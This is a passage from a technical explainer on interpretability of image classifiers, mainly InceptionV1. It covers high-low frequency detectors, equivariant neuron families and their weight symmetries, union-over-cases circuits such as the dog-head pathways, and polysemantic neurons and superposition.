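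In these three networks, the researchers factored the weights between consecutive convolutions, so the result didn't depend on multiplying through a bottleneck and ignoring its ReLU. The comparison is cleanest for AlexNet, which has no such bottlenecks. ResNetV2-50 has them, but the researchers started from the bottleneck's output instead of skipping it. These cases make it unlikely that the two factors are an artefact of InceptionV1's bottleneck or of expanded weights.

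The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The figure for AlexNet is less precise because the network has only eight layers with weights. Moving the detectors by one layer would change the figure by more than ten percentage points.

All these networks learned from photographs, in which cameras often blur the background. The researchers also found candidate detectors, covering three directions of change, in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places. They expected the detectors to appear with most practical datasets, but acknowledged that a synthetic dataset might not produce them.

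Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the same feature in a layer's activations rather than in individual neurons. They collected the photographs that most strongly activated InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and mixed them with an equal number of random ones. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on layer activations in ResNet-18 networks to separate the two sets. The probes did best in intermediate layers.

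A probe could succeed by detecting any kind of boundary, so Konz and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish these photographs from ones that strongly activated InceptionV1's boundary and curve detectors. Accuracy was roughly 75% to 90%, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had only 20 images, so the difference between 75% and 90% is three images.

These results suggest that ResNet-18 also represents changes in frequency as distinct from ordinary boundaries. They don't show that it has a separate neuron for each direction or builds the feature from the same two factors. Probes restricted to a few neurons performed considerably worse, but that is hard to interpret because the photographs include changes in every direction. Such a probe would miss some of them even if each direction had its own detector.

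### Similar neurons in mice

Neuroscientists have since found a partial counterpart in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, while mice viewed photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to create 20 images that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite the neuron strongly. When the mice viewed these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best images, compared with the predicted 85%.

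For many neurons, the images had two parts. In one part, the neuron responded to any crop of a certain texture, while in the other it needed a specific pattern. The texture part had the higher spatial frequency in about 77% of the 1,200 neurons analysed, and the lower frequency in about 5%.

Ding and colleagues also tested the predictive network on artificial images made of striped patterns. For 99.1% of the mouse neurons, the image with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary between two patterns. Three of the four kinds of image had such a boundary, so a high percentage was likely anyway. However, most of the simulated neurons based on classical models of the visual cortex preferred the kind without a boundary. The two patterns in the preferred image differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the mouse neurons, and only in orientation for 21.6%.

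They write that this organization "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), called it a "striking resemblance" and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the mouse neurons are more selective. Replacing the pattern in the fixed part with pieces of random photographs reduced their responses to 55%, whereas the tests on InceptionV1 suggest that its detectors respond to smooth texture in general.

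The mouse study therefore supports the idea that a change in spatial frequency is a useful feature for a visual system, but it doesn't test the proposed circuit. Ding and colleagues did examine connections, using an electron microscope map of another mouse's brain that covered 706 connected pairs of neurons. Connected neurons tended to prefer similar images, and the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation than the sending neuron. They didn't examine whether neurons for fine and smooth texture connect to opposite sides of a two-part neuron.

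The available connections couldn't have settled that question because they ran between neurons in the same layers of the cortex, whereas InceptionV1's circuit runs from one layer to the next. The neurons were also all excitatory, so the connections included no equivalent of the negative weights that make up half of each detector's pattern. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to show how several inputs jointly shape one of these neurons, which would allow a closer comparison with the weights into mixed3a.

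## Equivariance: one weight pattern repeated in rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies

The 15 high-low frequency detectors share one pattern of weights, rotated from one detector to the next, so anyone who understands how one is wired knows most of what there is to know about the others. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues describe many such families in InceptionV1, and report finding at least some in every network they had studied that was trained on natural images. They call this equivariance, a term from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

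### Transforming the image and exchanging the neurons

A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in a given group:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

g acts on the input on the left and on the output on the right, where it can take a different form. Convolution is the standard example. Moving a photograph by eight pixels moves the activations of mixed3a by one position on their grid, apart from effects at the edges. Pooling and strides make the symmetry approximate, because a move of three pixels has no exact counterpart on that grid.

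For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees, and f(x) is the list of their ten activations at one position. Suppose a curve produces the activations (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), listed in order of orientation. Rotating the image by 36 degrees around that position should give (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so rotating the image shifts the activations along the list. The circuits researchers tested this by rotating images that excited one detector, and found that as that detector's activation fell, its neighbour's rose. The detectors' orientations aren't evenly spaced, so the equation holds only roughly.

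A neuron is invariant if the transformation leaves its activation unchanged. This is the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

| Transformation | Families | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, high-low frequency detectors, lines, edges | Early vision |
| Change of hue | One colour in the centre and the opposite colour around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
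| Hue and rotation together | One colour on one side and the opposite colour on the other | Early vision |
| Mirroring | Dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |
| Change of size | Circles | Small ones in early layers, large ones later |

Some families repeat before a full turn, because a line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation and a hatched texture looks the same after 90. For colour contrast, rotating by 180 degrees has the same effect as replacing each hue with its opposite.

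Not every family fits the definition. Circle detectors of different sizes are mostly in different layers, so enlarging the image can't simply exchange neurons within one layer. InceptionV1 also has dog-head detectors for long and short snouts, and no simple operation on a photograph turns a long snout into a short one. Olah and colleagues include these cases because the neurons still look like variants of one template.

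### The matching symmetry in the weights

If T replaces each neuron with its transformed counterpart, the weights of an equivariant circuit satisfy:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Convolution guarantees equivariance to shifts, since the weight between two positions depends only on the offset between them. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 is also approximately equivariant to rotations and changes of hue, though nothing in the network guarantees this.

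When T rotates or mirrors the image, the kernel slice has to turn as well. Writing R for the rotation of an offset u, the full condition is:

W(Ru, T(c), T(k)) = W(u, c, k)

Rotating the image moves the activation that neuron c had at offset u to neuron T(c) at offset Ru. The weighted sum for T(k) on the rotated image then contains the same products as the sum for k on the original. If k and T(k) also have the same bias, their pre-activations are equal.

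On a square grid, only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees move every offset exactly onto another offset. Rotating a 5×5 slice by 36 degrees spreads its weights over neighbouring positions, so a family of ten couldn't satisfy the condition perfectly even if its orientations were evenly spaced.

### A family of four curve detectors

Olah and colleagues illustrate the condition with four early and four late curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. Early detectors excite late detectors with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. A simplified version with 3×3 slices needs four templates, one for each direction the curve can bulge.

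| Template | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-up | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| E-right | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| E-down | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| E-left | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Each template is the one above it after a quarter turn clockwise. The matrix of weights, with the sideways connections set to zero for simplicity, is:

| Early detector | Late up | Late right | Late down | Late left |
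|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | E-up | 0 | −½ E-down | 0 |
| Right | 0 | E-right | 0 | −½ E-left |
| Down | −½ E-up | 0 | E-down | 0 |
| Left | 0 | −½ E-right | 0 | E-left |

A quarter turn moves each entry one row down and one column to the right, wrapping around at the edges, and rotates the slice inside it. For example, −½ E-up in the third row becomes −½ E-right in the fourth.

Suppose an arch activates the early "up" detector at the three positions where E-up has a 1. The late "up", "right", "down" and "left" detectors then have pre-activations (3, 0, −1, 0). The value for "down" is −1 because two of the three positions overlap with E-down. After a quarter turn of the image, the early "right" detector is active where E-right has a 1, and the pre-activations are (0, 3, 0, −1), the same numbers shifted by one place.

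Both parts of the symmetry are necessary. If late "right" took its input from early "right" but through the unrotated slice E-up, only two of the three active positions would line up with its weights, and it would get 2 instead of 3.

The matrix has 16 slices with 144 weights in total, but the symmetry leaves only four independent slices (36 weights), one for each difference in angle between the early and late detectors. In this example, two of those four slices are zero. Ten detectors connected to ten others would have 100 slices, ten of them independent. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a program's code, which a reader has to understand only once. A reader still has to check that the copies match, and the real connections are more complicated than this example.

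### Why the symmetry survives a ReLU

Most readings of weights across several layers become approximate because they leave out the ReLUs. Equivariance doesn't have this problem. A ReLU applies the same rule to each neuron separately, so the neurons can change places before or after it with the same result. For any permutation P:

ReLU(P·z) = P·ReLU(z)

In the example above, ReLU turns (3, 0, −1, 0) into (3, 0, 0, 0) and the shifted list (0, 3, 0, −1) into (0, 3, 0, 0). The positions that ReLU sets to zero shift along with the list. If several consecutive layers have the weight symmetry, their combination has it too, even with the ReLUs included.

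In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) give a short proof that an invertible matrix commutes with a ReLU only if it permutes the neurons and perhaps multiplies them by positive numbers. Negative multipliers fail because ReLU(−2) is 0 while −ReLU(2) is −2. Mixing neurons also fails, so treating an NMF factor, which mixes neurons, as a single neuron causes errors when a circuit is read through a ReLU.

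Local response normalization can break the symmetry because it divides each activation by a value computed from neighbouring channels, and exchanging the members of a family changes which channels are neighbours. The effect would be small as long as the divisor stays nearly constant.

The bottlenecks are a bigger concern, because a symmetric product of weights can hide an asymmetric circuit. Suppose mirroring the image swaps two inputs, A and B, which feed a bottleneck with channels s = ReLU(A + B) and d = ReLU(A − B). The outputs are ½(s + d) and ½(s − d). Without the ReLUs, the outputs equal A and B, so the expanded weights are symmetric. With the ReLUs, the input (1, 0) gives (1, 0), but the mirrored input (0, 1) gives (½, ½) instead of (0, 1). The rotating slices in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b are products of this kind. They are good evidence of equivariance only if the 32 bottleneck channels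 also swap places when the image rotates, or if their ReLUs rarely matter.

### Creating a symmetric family from invariant inputs

Olah and colleagues sort equivariant circuits by whether the transformation changes the inputs, the outputs or both. When it changes only the outputs, as with the high-low frequency detectors, each input connects to the different outputs through rotated or mirrored copies of one weight pattern.

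Two mirrored neurons respond to a human beside an animal. In the neuron that responds to a human on the left, human detectors excite on the left and inhibit on the right, while other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. The other neuron has the same weights with left and right swapped. The human and dog detectors don't need to encode the left-right arrangement of the scene, because the positions of the weights encode it.

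### Combining a family into an invariant neuron

Detectors for green on one side and purple on the other feed neurons that respond to green in the centre with purple around it. At the right edge of the green spot, green is on the left and purple is on the right, so the detector for that arrangement has a positive weight there. At the top edge, the detector for green below and purple above has the positive weight. The orientation of the positively weighted detector rotates with position around the spot. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs swapped.

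Rotating the image changes which contrast detector responds at each position around the spot, but this only reorders the terms in the sum. The output neuron therefore gives the same response at every rotation for which the family has a member.

Circle detectors are built in the same way, from curve detectors that each match the part of the outline where they sit. If the curves bend away from the centre instead, the neuron detects a shape that the article calls an evolute. Similar patterns recur at three sizes as well as at every angle, connecting small curves in conv2d2 to a small circle in mixed3a, medium curves in mixed3a to a medium evolute in mixed3b, and large curves in mixed3b to a large circle and evolute in mixed4a. Earlier line detectors can also make a circle or a set of diverging lines, depending on whether the lines are perpendicular to the direction of the centre or point towards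 it.

Sometimes the network creates a symmetric family of neurons and combines its members almost immediately. It first combines a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor into detectors for colour on one side and grey on the other, in various orientations. It then combines these into neurons for grey surrounded by colour, or colour surrounded by grey, which have no orientation. Similarly, it merges mirrored detectors for left- and right-facing dog heads into one dog-head detector.

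### Connecting one family to another

When the transformation changes both inputs and outputs, the weight depends on the relation between them. Two layers of colour detectors give a simple case, because hue has no spatial direction and the slices don't need to turn. A late detector is excited by the early detector for the same hue, inhibited by those for slightly different hues and nearly unaffected by those for very different ones. The weight is therefore a function of the distance between the hues on the colour wheel:

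W(h₁ → h₂) = w(h₂ − h₁)

With ten evenly spaced hues, 100 connections reduce to ten, or to six if only distance around the wheel matters, not direction. In the earliest layers, very different colours inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues suggest that the inhibition comes from similar hues at this later stage because the network has already distinguished very different colours, and only close ones still need separating.

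The connections from colour contrasts to lines combine two symmetries, one in rotation and one in hue. Contrasts in which the colour changes across the line excite a horizontal line detector, and those in which it changes along the line inhibit it. A vertical line detector has the same weights turned by 90 degrees. Both detectors weight every hue equally. Rotation therefore changes both the inputs and the outputs of this circuit, while a change of hue affects only the inputs.

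### Missing members and unequal copies

The circuits in these examples are cleaner than usual. Olah and colleagues chose the hue detectors for their straightforward connections, and the curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. Other colour detectors respond to a range such as yellow to red and have more complicated weights. The chosen examples show that the pattern exists, but not how closely a typical family follows it.

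According to the article, some families are missing rotated copies, and one member may be wired slightly differently from the others or have an exception of its own. Someone who studied only the other members would miss the exception. Finding the families required looking through neurons by hand.

Some of the holes may come from looking only at single neurons. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations. These small networks rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each a combination of neurons. In tests with drawn curves, some directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations for which no neuron existed. The layer's set of curve features is therefore more complete than its set of curve neurons. The weight symmetry would then have to hold between combinations of neurons, so a diagram of single neurons wouldn't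 show it.

Equivariance can also be measured numerically, without relying on chosen examples. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, rotated images and compared each channel's response with the rotated response of every channel in the layer. They took the highest correlation as the channel's equivariance score. In the early and middle layers of small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, scores for rotation equivariance were much higher than scores for invariance. The researchers concluded that the networks learn rotated copies in separate channels more than symmetric features in one channel. This held whether or not the training digits were rotated.

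Part of that difference comes from the measure, which picks the best match out of all channels, so a channel can score well by chance. Comparing the scores with those of an untrained network would show how much is chance. Across six networks trained on ImageNet, the scores for rotation had little correlation with accuracy. Having many rotated copies doesn't obviously make a classifier better, though six networks are too few to settle this.

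### A network forced to have 16 rotated copies

Researchers can also build the symmetry into a network by sharing weights between rotated copies. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune it, and its test accuracy was "abysmal".

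Its version of mixed3b nevertheless contained counterparts of several large InceptionV1 families: detectors for curves, object boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and parting fur. Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction and a useful safeguard against fooling themselves in research that relies heavily on judging pictures.

The design guaranteed the 16 copies, so their existence isn't evidence. The experiment tested which features the copies would detect, and the network could have learned unfamiliar ones. The familiar features evidently form even in a network that classifies poorly, but the comparison can't show that a good classifier with the same constraint would keep them. The researchers matched feature visualizations by eye and didn't report comparing the weights, so the experiment supports the families more than the circuits that produce them.

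### When an equivariant network must have equivariant layers

Bökman and Kahl found that a network can respond identically to a photograph and its mirror image even when not all of its layers are equivariant to mirroring. Their simplest example has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which receives only the first input and has an outgoing weight of 0. Exchanging the inputs can change the hidden neuron's activation, but the output is always 0.

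If a network with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them is equivariant, and both weight matrices are square and invertible, then each layer must also be equivariant. The transformation then permutes the hidden neurons and may also rescale them by positive factors. The assumption about the matrices is strong, and a bottleneck that reduces 256 channels to 32 can't satisfy it because its weight matrix isn't square.

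A network that is too small can do better without equivariant layers. Suppose it has to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x, with one hidden neuron and no bias. An equivariant hidden layer would have to ignore the sign of x, which forces its weight to 0 and makes the output always 0. The network ReLU(x) is right for every positive x, so it halves the average error when positive and negative inputs are equally common. With two hidden neurons, an equivariant network can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

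Bökman and Kahl also describe a case closer to photographs, in which every image that contains a certain shape also contains that shape's mirror image. A detector for just one of the two shapes is then enough for the network to respond identically to each image in the dataset and its mirrored copy. They suggest that textures such as elephant skin, which appear in many orientations within one photograph, could have this effect. A missing detector in one of InceptionV1's families might therefore do no harm on the images the network usually receives.

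They conjecture that layers end up close to equivariant when a network is trained in the usual way on images that are as likely to appear mirrored as not. To test this, they mirrored every kernel slice in a trained network, permuted the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every layer were equivariant, the mirrored and permuted copy would equal the original, and averaging would change nothing.

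| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Original accuracy | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (older recipe) | 76.1% | 72.5% |
| With a penalty for responding differently to mirrored photographs | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| DINO, which learns without labels | 75.3% | 62.4% |

Averaging two separately trained ResNet50 networks lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the first network is much closer to its own mirror image than to another network. The contrast is weaker for VGG11, a smaller network trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. Its relative loss was 4.0% for a network and its mirror image and 5.1% for two separate networks. DINO's large drop is odd, because its training also encourages similar responses to mirrored photographs. But a large drop doesn't prove that the layers lack the symmetry, since the procedure for matching channels may miss the right permutation.

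*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, January 2026) proves a more general result for networks of any depth. It assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function differ only by symmetries that the activation function allows, such as relabelling the hidden neurons.

The proof is easiest to follow for a classifier whose output doesn't change when its input is mirrored. Mirroring the input has the same effect as mirroring the first-layer weights, so the network with mirrored weights computes the same function as the original. By identifiability, the mirrored weights must be the original weights with the neurons relabelled. Every filter therefore has a mirrored partner or is symmetric itself, and the same relabelling carries through to the later layers.

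Unused neurons are an exception. A neuron with incoming weights of 2 and 3 responds unequally to its two inputs, but if its outgoing weight is 0, the network's output can still be symmetric. Shahverdi and colleagues remove this exception by setting the unused neuron's incoming weights to zero, which doesn't change the function the network computes.

Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some activation functions, including tanh, but the problem remains open for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Because of it, a pair of neurons can pass a number on unchanged, and the network can mix such numbers in ways that no permutation describes. When Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10 with a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry, those with tanh in the first layer learned symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, some with opposite signs.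 An image-reconstruction network with GELU, a smooth function that satisfies the same identity as ReLU, instead learned many filters paired with their negatives. InceptionV1 has similar pairs in conv2d0, but conv2d1 adds their outputs instead of subtracting one from the other, so the ReLU doesn't cancel.

Neither theorem explains the rotated families in InceptionV1, because both assume a network whose output respects the symmetry exactly. Training on upright photographs does little to make a classifier respond the same way to upside-down ones. A more likely cause is that small patches of a photograph contain edges and curves at every angle, even though the whole photograph has a clear top and bottom. This would fit Olah and colleagues' observation that rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers, where neurons respond to larger areas, while mirrored pairs become common.

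### Finding the families automatically

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, replaced the manual search for families in mixed3b with a modified sparse autoencoder. Gorton ran 32 versions of each photograph through InceptionV1, 16 rotations of the original and 16 of its mirror image. Gorton recorded the layer's activations at the matching point in every version, then trained the autoencoder to predict all 32 sets of activations from those of the original photograph alone.

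Each learned feature is a list of 32 blocks, one for each rotated or reflected version of the image. Rotating a feature means shifting its blocks. To measure whether two features belong together, Gorton compared all 32 rotations and reflections of one with the other and kept the highest similarity. By this measure, two curve features at different angles are nearly identical.

A map that places similar features close together showed distinct clusters, which largely matched the families that the circuits researchers had found by hand. One cluster ranged gradually from divots to corners. Comparing the blocks within a feature revealed its symmetry. The blocks of a curve feature matched only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after a half turn.

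Gorton found the clusters clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the comparison changed both the training method and the similarity measure. The map for the ordinary autoencoder used plain similarity, without trying the 32 transformations, so its rotated copies were less likely to land together. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new similarity measure. The method also describes features in a single layer, so someone would still have to check whether the weights between two automatically found families have the matching symmetry.

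The lists of blocks grow with the number of transformations. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) avoids this by learning one matrix that predicts how a quarter turn of the image changes a layer's activations. In a convolutional network trained to reconstruct images of simple shapes, the matrix explained 99% of the variance in the rotated activations, compared with 18% when assuming that rotation leaves the activations unchanged. For a network trained on galaxy images, the figures were 94% and 91%, so the matrix added much less.

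Such a matrix can mix neurons in any proportion, which suits features spread over several neurons. But only permutations with positive rescaling commute with a ReLU, so a matrix that fits one layer well may not fit the next.

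## Union over cases: how separate detectors are combined into an invariant one

InceptionV1 often merges mirrored or rotated detectors soon after creating them. In this motif, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases," separate neurons detect separate cases and a later neuron responds to any of them. Their main example in *Zoom In* is a circuit for dogs' heads.

### Two pathways for dogs' heads

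The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, run through three of these layers and inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways then excite invariant neurons, which respond to a head facing either way.

The inhibition sharpens the contrast between the two cases. Suppose a head turned partly towards the camera gives the left pathway an activation of 1 and the right pathway 0.6, and each layer subtracts half of the opposing activation. After one layer the activations are 0.7 and 0.1, and after two they are 0.65 and 0.

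Some neurons in the pathways detect a head together with a neck, and their kernel slices have positive weights from head detectors only on the correct side. A left-facing head excites the left-facing neuron when the head is to the left of the neck, but not when it is to the right.

In the merging step, the positive weights for left-facing heads extend to the right from the centre of the slice, and those for right-facing heads extend to the left. Because the rest of the head lies behind the snout, this puts the snout at the centre in both cases. An active invariant neuron therefore indicates roughly where the snout is, whichever way the dog faces. If both sets of weights were centred on the middle of the head, the snout could be on either side of that position.

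### The simpler detector the network could have learned

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this circuit, because a neuron could also be invariant to direction by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. To illustrate the difference with a small model, let S_L and S_R be the activations of a snout detector on the left and right, and F_L and F_R those of a fur detector.

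left-facing = max(0, S_L + F_R − ½S_R − ½F_L − 1)

right-facing = max(0, S_R + F_L − ½S_L − ½F_R − 1)

union = left-facing + right-facing

jumble = ½(S_L + S_R + F_L + F_R)

| Image | Left-facing | Right-facing | Union | Jumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout left, fur right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout right, fur left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two snouts, no fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout and fur both on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

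Only the union neuron rejects the two images with wrongly arranged parts, yet the two neurons have identical expanded weights. A snout on the left has a weight of 1 through the left-facing detector and −½ through the right-facing one, for a total of ½, and the other three inputs have the same total. Someone who multiplied the weights through the oriented detectors would wrongly conclude that the network had learned to detect the parts in any arrangement.

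The real neurons may combine both designs. Olah and colleagues mention that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors more directly, without going through the left and right pathways. In the model, if a direct pathway added ¼ for each part, the union neuron's output would be 1.5 for a proper head and 0.5 for two snouts.

*Zoom In* doesn't report how much each pathway contributes. Testing the network on images of dogs' heads with the parts rearranged would help to measure this. Olah and colleagues planned a later article testing their theory of the circuit by editing the circuit's weights, but no later article in the series did so. The ablation of the right-facing head-and-neck detector in Olah's slides is evidence that one pathway plays a role, but it doesn't show how much the invariant neurons depend on that pathway.

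A later study, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar merger without reading the weights. It removed features from mixed4b's activations and looked for the feature in mixed4c that this affected most. For features that detect left-facing and right-facing animals, this was the same feature, which detects animals' faces. The study didn't report whether either input alone was enough to activate the face feature, as a union requires, or whether the two inputs inhibited each other.

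### Complex Gabor neurons

The motif appears as early as conv2d1. Many neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, which respond to edges in one orientation and have weights that form a patch of light and dark stripes. These filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights. In conv2d1, neurons that the circuits researchers call complex Gabors are excited by both members of a pair and by other Gabor filters with similar orientations. They therefore detect an edge whichever side is dark and are less sensitive to its exact position.

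For example, the table shows the responses of a filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) at the two pixels next to an edge, in a row of pixels where dark is −1 and light is 1.

| Edge | Centre of filter | Weighted sum | Gabor | Its negative | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light | Last dark pixel | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark to light | First light pixel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Light to dark | Last light pixel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
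| Light to dark | First dark pixel | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each Gabor neuron detects half the cases, and its partner detects the rest. The network also applies max pooling between the two layers, which could provide some of the same tolerance. If a pooling window covered both pixels, its output for the first Gabor neuron would be 2 for either kind of edge.

Unlike the dog-head neurons, complex Gabors have no spatial arrangement in their weights, because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution with one weight per input.

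The network needs pairs because the ReLU erases negative responses. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, found that many filters in AlexNet's first layer have a partner that is nearly their opposite, much more so than among random filters. The effect faded in deeper layers. They suggested that the network learns the second filter to recover the erased responses. When they gave each filter two outputs, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the pairs disappeared, which is good evidence for this explanation.

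Shang and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value |x|, which merges the two cases immediately. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average error was 38.5% with ReLUs and 37.2% with absolute values. Keeping the two outputs separate reduced the error to 36.2% with half as many parameters. So it can help to keep the cases available separately, as InceptionV1 does by having both oriented and invariant head detectors.

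### From OR to XOR

Let A and B be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let w be the strength of the inhibition between them:

output = max(0, A − wB) + max(0, B − wA)

| w | Neither on | One on | Both on | Behaves like | Expanded weight of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A sum, or rough OR | 1 |
| ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR | ½ |
| ¾ | 0 | 1 | ½ | Between OR and XOR | ¼ |
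| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | XOR | 0 |

Olah and colleagues write that the dog-head circuit has some "XOR like properties" because of its mutual inhibition. They don't say how strong the inhibition is, so we can't place the circuit in a particular row. The XOR behaviour would apply only where evidence for both directions occurs close together, since two dogs standing well apart would each activate their own pathway at a different position.

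Without the ReLUs, the output would be (1 − w)(A + B). This is correct when both inputs are on, but when only A is on, it gives 1 − w instead of 1 because it still includes the negative term −wA. The expanded weights are therefore accurate for a rare image with heads facing both ways in one place, but too small for an ordinary photograph of one dog. At w = 1 they are zero, as in the |L − R| example of the boundary detector.

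Repeated inhibition makes the problem worse. With w = ½ at two successive layers, the expanded weight is ½ × ½ = ¼, but a clear left-facing head still produces an output of 1.

Reading one layer at a time avoids this cancellation. It shows that the pathways inhibit each other and that both excite the invariant neuron, so it gets the circuit's structure right even if the strengths are uncertain. This method still omits the ReLUs in the bottlenecks. Neuron 409 in mixed4b, one of the dog-head detectors, is in a 5×5 branch whose bottleneck has 24 channels. The published slices show excitation from both kinds of head, so the two cases haven't cancelled at this step, but the bottleneck could change how strongly each one excites the neuron.

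### Related cases and unrelated meanings

Neuron 55 in mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars, also combines separate cases. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and use "polysemantic" for those whose cases are unrelated. A neuron that adds left-facing and right-facing head detectors can have the same weights as one that adds cat and car detectors, so combining related cases needn't differ mathematically from combining unrelated ones.

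We can use an output neuron's category to judge whether its cases belong together, but neurons in hidden layers have no such category. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the photographs in each category and started a separate feature visualization from the average of each group. For the grocery store neuron, the visualizations showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front, which look very different but are all grocery stores.

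Separate circuits don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic either. Hamblin and colleagues studied a neuron in AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and metal cylinders. They pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to one or the other. At high levels of pruning, each circuit lost much of the response it wasn't pruned to preserve, which makes it unlikely that the neuron detects one hidden property common to both. But a circle detector also split into separate circuits for arcs at different angles. These circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernel slices, even though the arcs are related parts of a circle.

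In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found the same ambiguity in ResNet-50. For each of the 100 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by the neuron's gradients, then sorted the photographs into two groups by the results. One neuron's photographs split into lipstick and boars, and another's into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. The procedure always returns as many groups as requested, so the split alone can't show whether the groups are related.

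People can also misjudge which cases are related. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons in a scene-recognition network with formulas of up to ten labelled concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for, but the connection is easy to miss. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 69% to be meaningful combinations and 31% polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful ones, 28 had formulas whose words weren't obviously related, so a reader who saw only the words could have misclassified them as polysemantic.

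The proportion also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) included weaker activations and classified about 85% of neurons as polysemantic. Many of the extra cases may not reflect distinct meanings, because the labels for weak activations were often lists of colours.

The weights provide some clues about whether the cases are related. In the dog-head circuit, the mirrored slices place the snout in the same position in both cases, which would be an odd coincidence if the cases were unrelated. This clue is less useful for a neuron like the grocery store one, because no simple transformation turns a shop front into a row of apples.

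How later neurons use a neuron's output is also evidence of whether it is invariant or polysemantic. A dog breed detector can use a head facing either way, so it doesn't need the two cases distinguished. If later neurons instead combined the output with other signals to recover only the cats or only the cars, that would suggest two separate meanings. To check this, a researcher would have to label those later neurons too, and some of them may also be polysemantic.

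## Superposition: features spread over unrelated neurons, and connections that mislead

Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to both dogs and cars even though the network has learned to tell them apart. One neuron in mixed4c is a fairly pure car detector, which detects windows at the top of its kernel slices and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car detector as pure, and the car signal goes to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

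The network therefore had a separate car signal and then mixed it with something else. Olah and colleagues present this as a case of superposition and conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

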